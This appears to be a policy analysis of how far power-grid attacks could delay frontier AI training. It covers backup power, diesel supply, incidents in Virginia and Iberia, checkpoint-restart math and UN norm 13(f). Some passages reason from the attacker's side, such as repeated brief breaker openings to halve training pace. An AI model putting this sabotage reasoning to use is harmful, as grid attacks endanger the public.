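When the voltage from the grid drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over, usually drawing on a bank of batteries, and the computers keep running. Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, says in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the switch happens within a fraction of a cycle. On the American grid, that is less than a sixtieth of a second.

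The batteries supply power only during short disturbances or, if the grid has failed, until a generator starts, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead, and its momentum supplies power until a diesel engine starts.

The generators have to run the cooling as well as the computers. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and AI chips sit much closer together than ordinary servers do. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts an ordinary rack of servers at about 10 kilowatts and an AI rack at more than 100, roughly the heat of 67 household space heaters. Fans can't remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and chillers outside release the heat into the air. Chips that kept working without the pumps would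 soon overheat, so a site whose batteries power the chips but not the pumps would have to slow or stop the chips until the generators were running.

### How long the diesel lasts

After the first minute, how long a data center can run without the grid depends on its fuel. A common rule of thumb is that a diesel generator burns about 70 gallons (265 liters) per megawatt-hour. A site drawing 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so it would burn 168,000 gallons a day. A large road tanker carries about 9,000 gallons, so the site would need about 19 loads a day, or one every 77 minutes.

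The rule of thumb of 70 gallons per megawatt-hour is consistent with the efficiency of diesel generators. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns 35 to 40 percent of it into electricity. That gives 14 to 16 kilowatt-hours per gallon, or 62 to 71 gallons per megawatt-hour. The figure of 70 is near the high end of that range, but even at 62 the site would need about 17 tankers a day.

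Standby generators can typically run for 24 to 48 hours, depending on the fuel available, according to the business news site BeBeez. A 100-megawatt site with that much fuel would have kept running through both Ukrainian blackouts without a delivery. In a four-day outage like those in Moore County and Berlin, it would need roughly 40 to 55 tanker loads after its tanks ran dry. It would need nearly 500 in an outage of 27 days, the time crews took to repair the Metcalf substation.

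A data center running on diesel generators can refuel more easily if the attacker cuts power only at the site's own substation. Fuel depots, pumps and traffic lights still work, and a wealthy company can probably buy all the diesel it needs. A regional blackout makes deliveries much harder, but it also cuts off everyone else in the area.

Operators can make their fuel last longer by shutting down part of the site. Two days' supply lasts about four days at half load. Pollution law also limits how long generators can run, at least in the United States. Sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permit requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that amount within a few hours. A government that wanted the cluster running could presumably relax the rule. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to switch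 to their generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

### Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers, and accidents there have shown several times how they react to trouble on the grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic controls tried to switch the line back on, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

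About 1,500 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power in the incident covered by DCD's *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them. Some of those controls count voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup until staff switch it back by hand. This is the main reason about 1,260 megawatts of load stayed off the grid for hours, although the grid could have supplied it.

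A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a fault on another 230,000-volt line caused about 3,800 megawatts of load to switch to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Wharton works for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. It was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. When the first data centers switched to backup power, the grid's voltage rose, and the high voltage caused a second group to switch too. According to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, the customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

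The load transferred in 2026 was nearly 19 times the load that the 2016 attack near Kyiv cut off. Neither NERC nor PJM reports that computers at any of the sites lost power. This is good evidence that backup power at conventional data centers starts when it should, even when dozens of sites need it at once. But it provides little evidence of how long backup power can last, because the grid was available throughout and operators could return to it whenever they were ready.

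The sudden disconnections also caused trouble for the grid. When a large load disconnects, generators briefly produce too much power, and both frequency and voltage rise. "These data centers are too sensitive," Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said in PJM's account of the July event. An attack that disturbed the grid near many data centers could therefore cause problems for other customers without directly cutting off anyone's power. American regulators have ordered new reliability rules for data centers by the end of 2026, and requirements to stay connected through brief disturbances should follow in 2027. Such rules would prevent unnecessary transfers to backup power, but they would not change what a site does when the grid has no power.

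### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The grid failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. At 12:33 p.m. the Spanish system lost 15 gigawatts in five seconds. Estimates of how long the blackout lasted range from 10 to 24 hours. *Spain's historic April 28 blackout sparks new debate over green energy shift* (Naishadham, 2025) gives up to 10 hours for parts of Spain, while *What Happens to the Internet When the Power Goes Out* (emergenCITY) gives about 23 hours for the peninsula. Power came back at different times in different places, which probably explains most of the difference.

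The most useful account of the data centers comes from ESpanix, a Spanish internet exchange, where networks connect to one another. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) lists the main data centers among the services that never stopped, "with one notable exception" that it does not name. Small data centers failed as the day went on.

Fuel was the main problem. Gas stations had no power for their pumps, and traffic jams trapped the tankers that were supposed to refill generators. One small data center in Madrid with a single generator drained the fuel from its employees' cars and had 20 minutes of fuel left when the power returned. Police escorted a public water company's tanker that was stuck in traffic. A government could also provide escorts for tankers supplying an AI cluster it considered important.

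Equinix, which runs data centers in Spain and Portugal, said all of them operated throughout the outage, according to BeBeez. UpCloud (2025) said customers of its Madrid data center saw no interruption, though the site temporarily had less redundancy than usual. Companies whose sites stayed up have more reason to say so than companies whose sites went down, so these statements can't show how many sites failed. Beck Peccoz is more useful because he reports failures as well as successes. Spain had 156 data centers and Portugal 41, but there seems to be no public count of how many kept running.

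The blackout ended before a typical 24-to-48-hour fuel supply would have run out. The large sites may never have needed a fuel delivery, and some of the small sites that did could not get one. Two more days without power could have stopped many more data centers. The accounts deal mainly with conventional sites and the internet, and do not describe how a large AI training cluster fared.

### AI chips with no backup

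Microsoft's AI data center near Atlanta, part of a series it calls Fairwater, would have fared worse. *Infinite scale* explains that Microsoft chose the site for its reliable grid supply, so it could run its AI chips without on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies or duplicate power connections. This saved money and let the data center open sooner.

Microsoft says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means that power is available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, compared with almost nine hours for three nines. The company thinks it can get four nines from the grid alone for what three nines would normally cost.

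The calculation makes sense for ordinary faults, but an availability figure like this is a poor guide to a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose the place and time and may strike again. The 2016 outage north of Kyiv lasted about 75 minutes, longer than Fairwater's target allows in a year.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 636 megawatts and that OpenAI probably uses the site alongside Microsoft. Running that equipment on diesel backup would burn more than a million gallons a day, or about 119 tanker loads, not counting fuel for cooling. A developer might choose to accept a rare outage rather than arrange for that much fuel.

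Microsoft's statement covers only the AI chips, so it leaves open whether the cooling, network or data storage has backup power. The site has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth out changes in demand, not as backup. The storage might keep some of the equipment running briefly after a power cut. The chips would then stop, and how much work they lost would depend on when they had last saved a checkpoint.

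A blackout confined to Georgia would also leave other Fairwater sites running. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to its first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, through a dedicated fiber network so that the two can share work. An attacker might have to cut power in both states to stop a project that used both sites.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that backup generators often match a data center's peak demand but sometimes fall well short of it, and that such shortfalls are increasingly common at the largest AI sites. It gives no count, so it is unclear how many AI sites lack full backup. Some AI developers still build backup on a large scale. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which serves the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators.

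Epoch AI's data are also too limited to settle the question. In early December 2026 the group estimated that its database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the sites in it are American. Epoch identifies generators from satellite images and pollution permits, which can show how many a site has or plans to install. But the generators may serve only the offices and network, so even a complete count would not show how many AI chips would keep running in a blackout.

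### AI sites with their own power plants

Other developers build gas plants at the data center, mainly because a grid connection can take years. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counts 59 planned or operating American projects of this kind, with about 90 gigawatts of generation. That is more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts was running in mid-2026, at four projects, and Elon Musk's company xAI had three quarters of that at its Colossus sites near Memphis.

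*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts that on-site plants will power about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. It also counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, which suggests that the plans are more serious than the small amount in operation implies. But delays are common, and Thomas expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by then, so on-site plants could supply between a sixth and nearly two thirds of that.

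Many data centers with on-site generation will also use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of only 12 projects that use on-site generation as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts announced. Epoch AI says nearly all AI data centers eventually get a grid connection.

How much power a data center loses in a blackout depends on how much of its load the local plant can carry. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center. If its own plant produces 250 megawatts, the site has to import the other 750 from the grid and would lose them in a blackout. With a 1,200-megawatt plant, it could supply itself.

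A data center with its own power plant would first have to disconnect from the failing grid without shutting down. The grid's heavy spinning machines normally resist sudden changes in frequency and supply the strong current that lets protection equipment detect a short circuit. A site that disconnects has to do both itself. Engines and turbines can do this fairly well, but batteries and fuel cells deliver much less current during a fault, so a site that relies on them needs other equipment to supply the rest.

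A grid blackout would not directly cut power to a data center with no grid connection. In September 2026, OpenAI was about to open one in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines and 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. A blackout could still affect its gas supply if wells or pipeline equipment needed grid power. Some developers plan for such failures with a second pipeline connection or stored fuel.

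Off-grid sites can also fail without being attacked. Holbrook and colleagues have seen plans for sites with two or three nines of availability without the grid, which means between nine hours and almost four days of outages a year. The developers of these sites already accept more downtime than the Ukrainian blackouts would have caused. To stop such a site for longer, an attacker would have to damage its power plant or fuel supply, and the law may treat a plant that serves one customer differently from one that serves a city.

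### Wear from AI's changing demand

AI training strains power equipment. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand for power repeatedly rises and falls. Demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and such swings shorten the life of the shafts that connect turbines to generators. xAI responded by installing 150 megawatts of batteries.

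Besides the problem with turbines, the swings in power demand make batteries, generators and cooling equipment break down or age early, according to The Star's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026). Microsoft reduces the swings at Fairwater by using its energy storage, giving the chips extra work when demand is low, and limiting the power they can draw.

The good record of backup power in Virginia and Spain is therefore a less certain guide to AI sites. A diesel generator that can carry a steady load of web servers for two days might struggle with the swings in a training run's power demand, especially without the grid to absorb them. The operator could reduce the strain by pausing the training and using the chips for steadier work, but the attacker would still have interrupted the training.

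### Which sites a regional blackout would stop

The table assumes that the blackout covers the whole region and that nobody attacks the data center itself.

| Power design | Effect on the AI chips |
|---|---|
| Grid supply with no backup for the chips, as at Fairwater Atlanta | They stop almost at once and stay off until power returns |
| Grid supply with diesel for part of the load | Some stop at once; the rest run while fuel lasts |
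| Grid supply with diesel for the full load | They can run for a day or two, and longer if tankers arrive |
| Grid supply and a small on-site plant | Most stop unless diesel makes up the difference |
| Grid supply and an on-site plant that can carry the full load | They keep running if the plant separates from the grid successfully |
| No grid connection | They keep running while the gas supply and the plant hold up |

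A short blackout like those caused by cyberattacks in Ukraine could stop the chips at Fairwater Atlanta for an hour or an evening, but it would probably not stop a site with full diesel backup. In a blackout of a week or more, the difference between the two would depend mostly on whether tankers could keep delivering diesel.

After an attack, a developer can also change how the data center gets its power. In 2024 xAI brought in mobile gas generators for Colossus 1 and had its first chips running roughly four months after work on the site began. A company that lost its substation could try the same if it could find generators and had a gas pipeline nearby. Replacing a large transformer may take two years or more, but the company might have its chips running again well before then, and perhaps in less than the six months that Delaney's definition of successful sabotage requires.

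## How much a power cut delays an AI training run

When the power fails at a site with no backup for its AI chips, the chips lose everything in their working memory. Once the power returns, they load the latest checkpoint from permanent storage and repeat the work they had done since it was saved.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) write in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a checkpoint holds the model, the state of the optimizer (the method that adjusts the model during training), and a marker for how far the run has got through its data. A run that resumes from a checkpoint can end up exactly where it would have been without the interruption. *Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (2026) examines whether training jobs could pause to relieve the grid. In its test on two GPUs (graphics processing units, the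 most common AI chips), all 18 restored runs matched uninterrupted training.

### How often to save

The chips in most large runs work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop them all. The average time between failures in a cluster is one component's average divided by the number of components (*Optimal Checkpointing Period*, 2013). If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 16,000 would have a failure about every 2.7 hours.

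A run that saves too often wastes time saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive it again from the time lost per failure:

lost time = *S* × *F*/*C* + *C*/2 + *R*

Here *S* is the time one save takes, *F* the average time between failures, *C* the interval between checkpoints and *R* the time to restart. The run saves *F*/*C* times between failures, which gives the first term. The second term is the work the run must repeat after a failure, which comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at *C* = √(2*SF*).

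Suppose a save takes one minute and the cluster fails every three hours, or 180 minutes. The best interval between saves is the square root of 360, or about 19 minutes. For each failure, the run spends about nine and a half minutes saving and another nine and a half repeating work, plus the time to restart. Three hours is realistic. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a 91 percent chance that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs breaks down within that time.

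A one-minute save is long by current standards. Saxena and colleagues explain that most of the saving now happens in the background, so the chips typically stop for only seconds. If they stop for one second, the formula gives an interval of about two and a half minutes between saves. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical intervals, but the system it describes saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent.

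### What large runs already lose to failures

Meta published the best-known record of interruptions to AI training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and over 54 days the run stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Planned work such as maintenance caused 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78 percent of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, and it needed significant intervention from staff only three times.

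Several later runs did better. ByteDance reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta reached 95 to 97 percent on about 32,000. Google reached 93 percent with Gemini 2.5, trained on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

A less practiced developer can lose much more time. Reflection AI trained its first openly released model on 6,144 GPUs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the run's 21.9 days was useful time. The rest included 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other work. The run had to recover 103 times. After a batch of fixes, useful time rose to 92.3 percent for the last fifth of the training steps.

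Restarting the whole cluster after each failure, the conventional method, starts to become impractical beyond about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. They divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so only the group with the fault restarts, and training time rises to 80 percent. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) project a failure every five minutes at 600,000 GPUs, where a full restart might take more than an hour. This extrapolation explains why developers of the largest clusters are working so hard on recovery.

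An attacker who cuts the power is therefore interrupting a run that its operators already expect to stop several times a day and have software to resume. But the new recovery methods are much less useful in a blackout, because they rely on the machines that are still working. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's system loses only tens of seconds after a local fault because the healthy chips keep running. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that swaps in spare machines and recovers in about 5 percent of the time an ordinary restart takes. In Meta's system, recovering groups copy the model from healthy ones.

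If every machine loses power, the run has to restart from its last checkpoint in permanent storage. Meta writes one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. The test of PHOENIX assumed one every 5,000 steps, which is nearly three hours. A developer who relies on fast recovery from ordinary faults may save permanent checkpoints less often, and would then lose somewhat more work in a power cut.

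### The delay from one power cut

The delay from a single cut has three parts:

delay = outage + restart time + half a checkpoint interval

This is the usual calculation for any computer failure, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) uses it with downtime from any cause in place of the outage. The work lost averages half the interval between saves, so an attacker who happened to strike just before a save would add only another half interval to the delay.

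A six-hour outage, as long as the worst of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, would delay a training run by about 10.25 hours at a site with no backup power, assuming the restart takes four hours and the run saves its progress every half hour. That total includes the outage, the restart and an average of 15 minutes of lost work. This adds about 0.5 percent to a 90-day (2,160-hour) run.

The four-hour restart is an assumption, and published restarts are much shorter. Reflection AI's run usually took about 10 minutes to complete its first step after a failure and another 50 minutes to return to 95 percent of its normal speed. But the power and cooling usually stay on during such restarts. After a blackout, staff also have to bring back the cooling, the network, the storage and thousands of machines. Reflection AI reports that "several power events rendered the entire fleet unusable", but it doesn't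 say how many there were or how long they lasted.

The table applies the formula to outages and repairs from earlier attacks, again assuming a four-hour restart, a checkpoint every half hour and no other source of power.

| Time without power | Delay | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours (north of Kyiv, 2016) | 5.5 hours | 0.25% |
| 6 hours (western Ukraine, 2015) | 10.25 hours | 0.5% |
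| 4 days (Moore County and Berlin) | 4.2 days | 4.6% |
| 27 days (repairs at Metcalf) | 27.2 days | 30% |

Restarting can cause most of the delay after a short outage, but a long outage delays the run by little more than its own length. The six-month delay that Delaney counts as success would therefore require an outage of nearly six months.

### Cutting the power again and again

The attacker could also repeat the cut. With a six-hour outage every week, the 90-day run would lose 10.25 of each week's 168 hours, or about 6 percent, and finish about six days late.

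Halving the pace of the run means taking away 84 hours of training a week. With one cut a week, each outage would have to last about 80 hours, or more than three days. After the first outage, the utility would be looking hard for the cause before the second week.

In theory, brief cuts are more efficient. Each one delays the run by 4.25 hours of restarting and repeated work, even if the power comes back at once. About 20 brief cuts a week, or nearly three a day, would halve the pace of training even though the power would hardly ever be off. This may be the best case for an attacker who can only open breakers. But it works only against chips without batteries, and the attacker has to keep access to the breakers after the first cut. In Ukraine, the hackers lost that access once crews switched the substations to manual control. The developer would also have a strong reason to speed up the restart.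 If restarting took one hour, the attacker would need 67 cuts a week to halve the pace.

### Machines that do not come back

The calculation assumes that the cluster works normally when the power returns, but some machines probably won't. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of how reliable two generations of NVIDIA chips are, explains that a machine that fails its reset stays out of service until someone replaces the GPU. Reflection AI tests every repaired machine for two to two and a half hours before using it again. Wan and colleagues warn that a restarted job may also receive degraded machines, which can cause new faults. In Reflection AI's run, 19 restarts ended in another crash before the job was back to full speed.

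Faulty machines that keep running can delay a training run more than machines that stop working. In Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. If a blackout left a few machines producing corrupted numbers, the run might restart on time and then lose days to wrong results.

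There is no good public figure for how many AI chips fail after a sudden loss of power, so estimates of the delay have to try different recovery times. If getting the machines working again took a week instead of four hours, the six-hour outage would delay the 90-day run by a little over seven days, or 8 percent. That would serve the attacker much better, but it is still a small part of six months.

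The developer can resume training before every machine is working again. Large clusters keep spares, though the number needed depends on how fast they recover. *Story of Two GPUs* estimates that an 800-GPU job with 40-minute recoveries needs 160 extra GPUs under one set of assumptions. Some systems can also continue with fewer chips, as Google's did while training Gemini 2.5. If 5 percent of the chips failed and replacements took a month, a run that continued on the rest would lose about a day and a half.

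### Damaged checkpoints

A power cut during a save can corrupt the newest checkpoint, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one. If checkpoints are saved every half hour, going back to the previous one loses another half hour of training. Storage systems can also fail to restart properly. Reflection AI's storage was slow or unreachable several times during normal operation, and a blackout puts more strain on such a system.

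In the worst case, the run loses every checkpoint and has to start again from the beginning. If this happened at a random moment in a 90-day run, the average delay would be 45 days. A power cut alone is unlikely to do this, because drives keep their data without electricity and a developer can store copies at another site. The attacker would also have to erase the checkpoints, perhaps with a wiper like those the hackers used in Ukraine. An attacker who can do that to the cluster's own computers has little need to cut the power.

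### Moving the work to other sites

Companies have started to spread training over several sites, partly because no single place has enough electricity. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* names land and power as the reasons for building its second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, so far from the first, in Wisconsin. Whether this protects a run from a power cut depends on how closely the sites work together. If they exchange results at every step, a delay in any part leaves all the other GPUs idle, as Microsoft acknowledges. A blackout in Atlanta could then stop the chips in Wisconsin too, until the software reorganized the job to run without the Atlanta site.

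Meta spreads its copies of the model over several buildings, but the buildings are close together, so a regional blackout could cut power to all of them.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a looser arrangement that Google has tested. Separate groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model, and a central program merges their results without waiting for all of them. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed one catches up when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent hardware failures, a cluster with eight learners did useful work 88 percent of the time. A single tightly linked group did so 58 percent of the time if it could shrink to work around faults, and 27 percent if it could not.

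Google has also used the method for real training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across four separate regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, close to what ordinary connections between data centers provide. In tests with Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

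If four equal sites shared a run in this way, the 10.25-hour stoppage at one of them would delay the whole run by only about two and a half hours. An attacker would have to black out all four regions to delay the run by the full 10.25 hours. However, a 12-billion-parameter model is small, and Reflection AI's model has about 40 times as many parameters. No public evidence yet shows the method working across distant sites for the largest models.

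A developer whose site has no power for weeks can move the run to another site rather than wait. Checkpoints often contain terabytes of data, according to Wan and colleagues, but sending ten terabytes over a 5-gigabit link takes only about four and a half hours. Finding enough linked chips is harder, though AI companies do rent them from one another. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If a company can rent chips this way, a long outage delays its run by the time it takes to get them and adapt the run to them, which could be far less than the time it takes to replace a transformer.

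### Research that does not depend on one long run

The 90-day run is also only a small part of AI development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6 and 12.3 percent over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The sample is small, and the figures measure spending, which is only a rough guide to the amount of computation.

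Given these shares, a developer can respond to a blackout that stops the main run by postponing experiments elsewhere and using their chips for the run. This works only if those chips are connected well enough for a large job. It also delays the experiments, which may slow the next model more than the current one. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the reverse arrangement, in which initial training stays at one site and later stages move elsewhere if that site runs short of power.

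Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is one of those later stages. It is easier to divide because many machines produce attempts separately while others update the model. Reflection AI ran this stage for four weeks on 10,500 GPUs. Its system fixed 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically, and when a fault took down several racks at once, the run lost only about 7 percent of one batch. A site-wide blackout would still stop all work there, but a run spread across several sites might only slow down if one of them lost power.

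The "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would probably look more like many copies of an AI system working on research problems at the same time than like a single long run. A copy that lost power would lose its work since the last save, and the developer could restart it wherever there were free chips. If the copies were spread evenly over ten sites, a blackout at one would stop a tenth of them.

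If AI had sped up progress tenfold, a 10.25-hour delay at every site would lose as much progress as a delay of more than four days did before. But the delay would still last 10.25 hours, and a rival several months behind would catch up by less than half a day.

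## The UN norm against peacetime attacks on critical infrastructure

A power cut that sets an AI developer back by only a few hours could still hurt the attacker diplomatically. The UN General Assembly has endorsed a norm against hacking infrastructure that serves another country's public, such as an electricity grid. Diplomats call it norm 13(f), after the paragraph in which a group of UN experts listed it in 2015.

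### Who agreed to the norm

The Group of Governmental Experts brought together specialists from 20 states to discuss security in the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks. The states included China, Russia, the United States, Israel and Pakistan, and the group reached consensus in June 2015, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Meyer (2020), a former Canadian ambassador, points out that all five permanent members of the Security Council took part and that all have significant offensive cyber capabilities.

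Under norm 13(f), a state should not carry out or knowingly assist ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that deliberately damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public". This is one of 11 norms. Under others, states should protect their own critical infrastructure, help a state whose infrastructure is under attack, and not harm one another's computer emergency teams. Grigsby notes in *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the list includes norms Washington had been promoting.

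The General Assembly adopted the resolution *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015) without a vote on 23 December 2015. ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019) notes that the resolution called on all member states "to be guided" by the experts' report.

In 2021, a new UN group of governmental experts and an Open-Ended Working Group that any member state could join revisited the norms. The experts warned that attacks on critical infrastructure endanger the population and can lead to escalation. In the working group's report, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, states listed energy, water, medical facilities and financial services as examples of critical infrastructure, but left each government to decide which infrastructure to designate as critical.

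A second working group finished in July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats norm 13(f) word for word and again describes the norms as voluntary. States had disagreed about whether to write new norms. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that Western governments preferred to work on the existing norms and leave new ones to the group's successor.

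### The Global Mechanism in 2026

That successor is a permanent UN body called the Global Mechanism. It held its first session in March 2026 and elected Egriselda López, an ambassador from El Salvador, as its chair. Russia objected to the procedure but not to López, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy group, warns that the body's consensus rule could slow its work if states take consensus to mean unanimity.

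The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive debate from 20 to 24 July. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union instead asked states to share how they carry out the 11 existing norms.

Pakistan's delegate called for clear commitments that health care, energy and water stay off-limits in peace and in conflict, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Such commitments would go well beyond norm 13(f), which covers only activity that already breaches a state's obligations.

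So far the mechanism has produced discussion, and the norm's wording has not changed since 2015. The mechanism's thematic groups are next due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The EU would like to discuss critical infrastructure in these groups.

### What the wording covers

Norm 13(f) is voluntary, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring it. The experts also wrote that norms do not limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The text of norm 13(f) includes the same condition and, read literally, applies only to infrastructure attacks that international law already forbids.

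The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the norm in roughly this way, as partly a restatement of existing law, especially during armed conflict. Meyer describes a broader ban on cyberattacks against infrastructure the public depends on, and leaves out the condition about existing obligations. The ICRC's reading is closer to the text, though Meyer's is probably closer to what most people would expect such a norm to mean.

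The condition matters for a state that wants to stop an AI project. A government that believed it had a legal right to sabotage a rival's cluster, perhaps under a treaty like the draft one that would permit cyber sabotage against violators, could argue that norm 13(f) did not apply. To invoke the norm, the rival would have to show that the attack broke a binding rule, such as the ban on the use of force or on coercive intervention.

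The norm covers only ICT activity, so it doesn't apply to attacks with missiles, rifles or carbon-fiber munitions, though they may break other rules. It covers both damage to infrastructure and impairment of its ability to serve the public, so it applies to hackers who cut power by opening a circuit breaker, even if they damage no equipment.

The norm's text does not mention peace or war, though governments often call it a peacetime norm. In wartime, most of the limits on attacks come from binding rules.

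### Public grids and private AI clusters

The norm plainly covers public grids. Governments routinely treat energy as critical infrastructure, and homes, hospitals and water systems depend on it. Hackers who black out a city to stop one data center can't plausibly claim to have spared public services.

The norm applies less clearly to a cut limited to one data center. If hackers open the breakers at a substation that serves a single company, the substation is still part of a designated grid, but no member of the public loses power. The host government would argue that the hackers had to enter a control system the utility also uses to serve everyone else, and that the utility might have to take that system offline, as the Ukrainian companies did. That argument is reasonable, but the attacker would have a better defense than after a regional blackout.

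The norm covers a private AI training cluster only if the host government designates it as critical or if it serves the public. In September 2024, Britain made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. But the government reserves critical status for the most important assets in each sector, so a British training cluster has a good claim to protection but is not automatically covered.

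The rules elsewhere fit AI clusters less well. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers companies that sell data center services but not those that run data centers purely for their own purposes, so it could exclude a developer training a model on its own site. In 2024 the United States kept its list of 16 critical sectors, which includes energy and information technology but has no separate entry for data centers. In the 2025 United Nations report, states named data centers among the systems increasingly vulnerable to attack, but that passage describes threats and gives data centers no special status.

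Governments can close such gaps at any time, because each one decides for itself what is critical. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm G* treats designation as a first step in protecting infrastructure. A government that feared sabotage could designate its largest AI clusters within days. The 2015 experts suggested that states also share which categories they consider critical. Sharing them would help the host government after an attack, since the attacker could hardly claim not to have known.

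Even if a cluster is designated as critical infrastructure, the norm may not cover an attack that does no damage. Wrecking the cluster's chips would fit the norm's wording about damage. But the wording about impairment refers to infrastructure's use in providing services to the public, and a cluster that only trains models provides no such service until the developer releases a model. An attacker who only paused the training could therefore argue that the public had lost nothing.

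This argument fails if the same site also runs models for customers. Hospitals, banks or government offices may depend on that service, and cutting the site's power would stop it along with the training. Likewise, an on-site gas plant that supplies only one private cluster doesn't serve the public as a city's power station does, unless the public depends on the cluster.

### How governments responded to the attacks on Ukraine

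The first blackout in Ukraine began at 3:30 p.m. (8:30 a.m. in New York) on the day the General Assembly endorsed the norm, so the power was probably already off when the Assembly met. E-ISAC estimates that the intruders broke into the companies' networks more than six months before the blackout, so they were probably already inside when Russia's expert joined the consensus in June.

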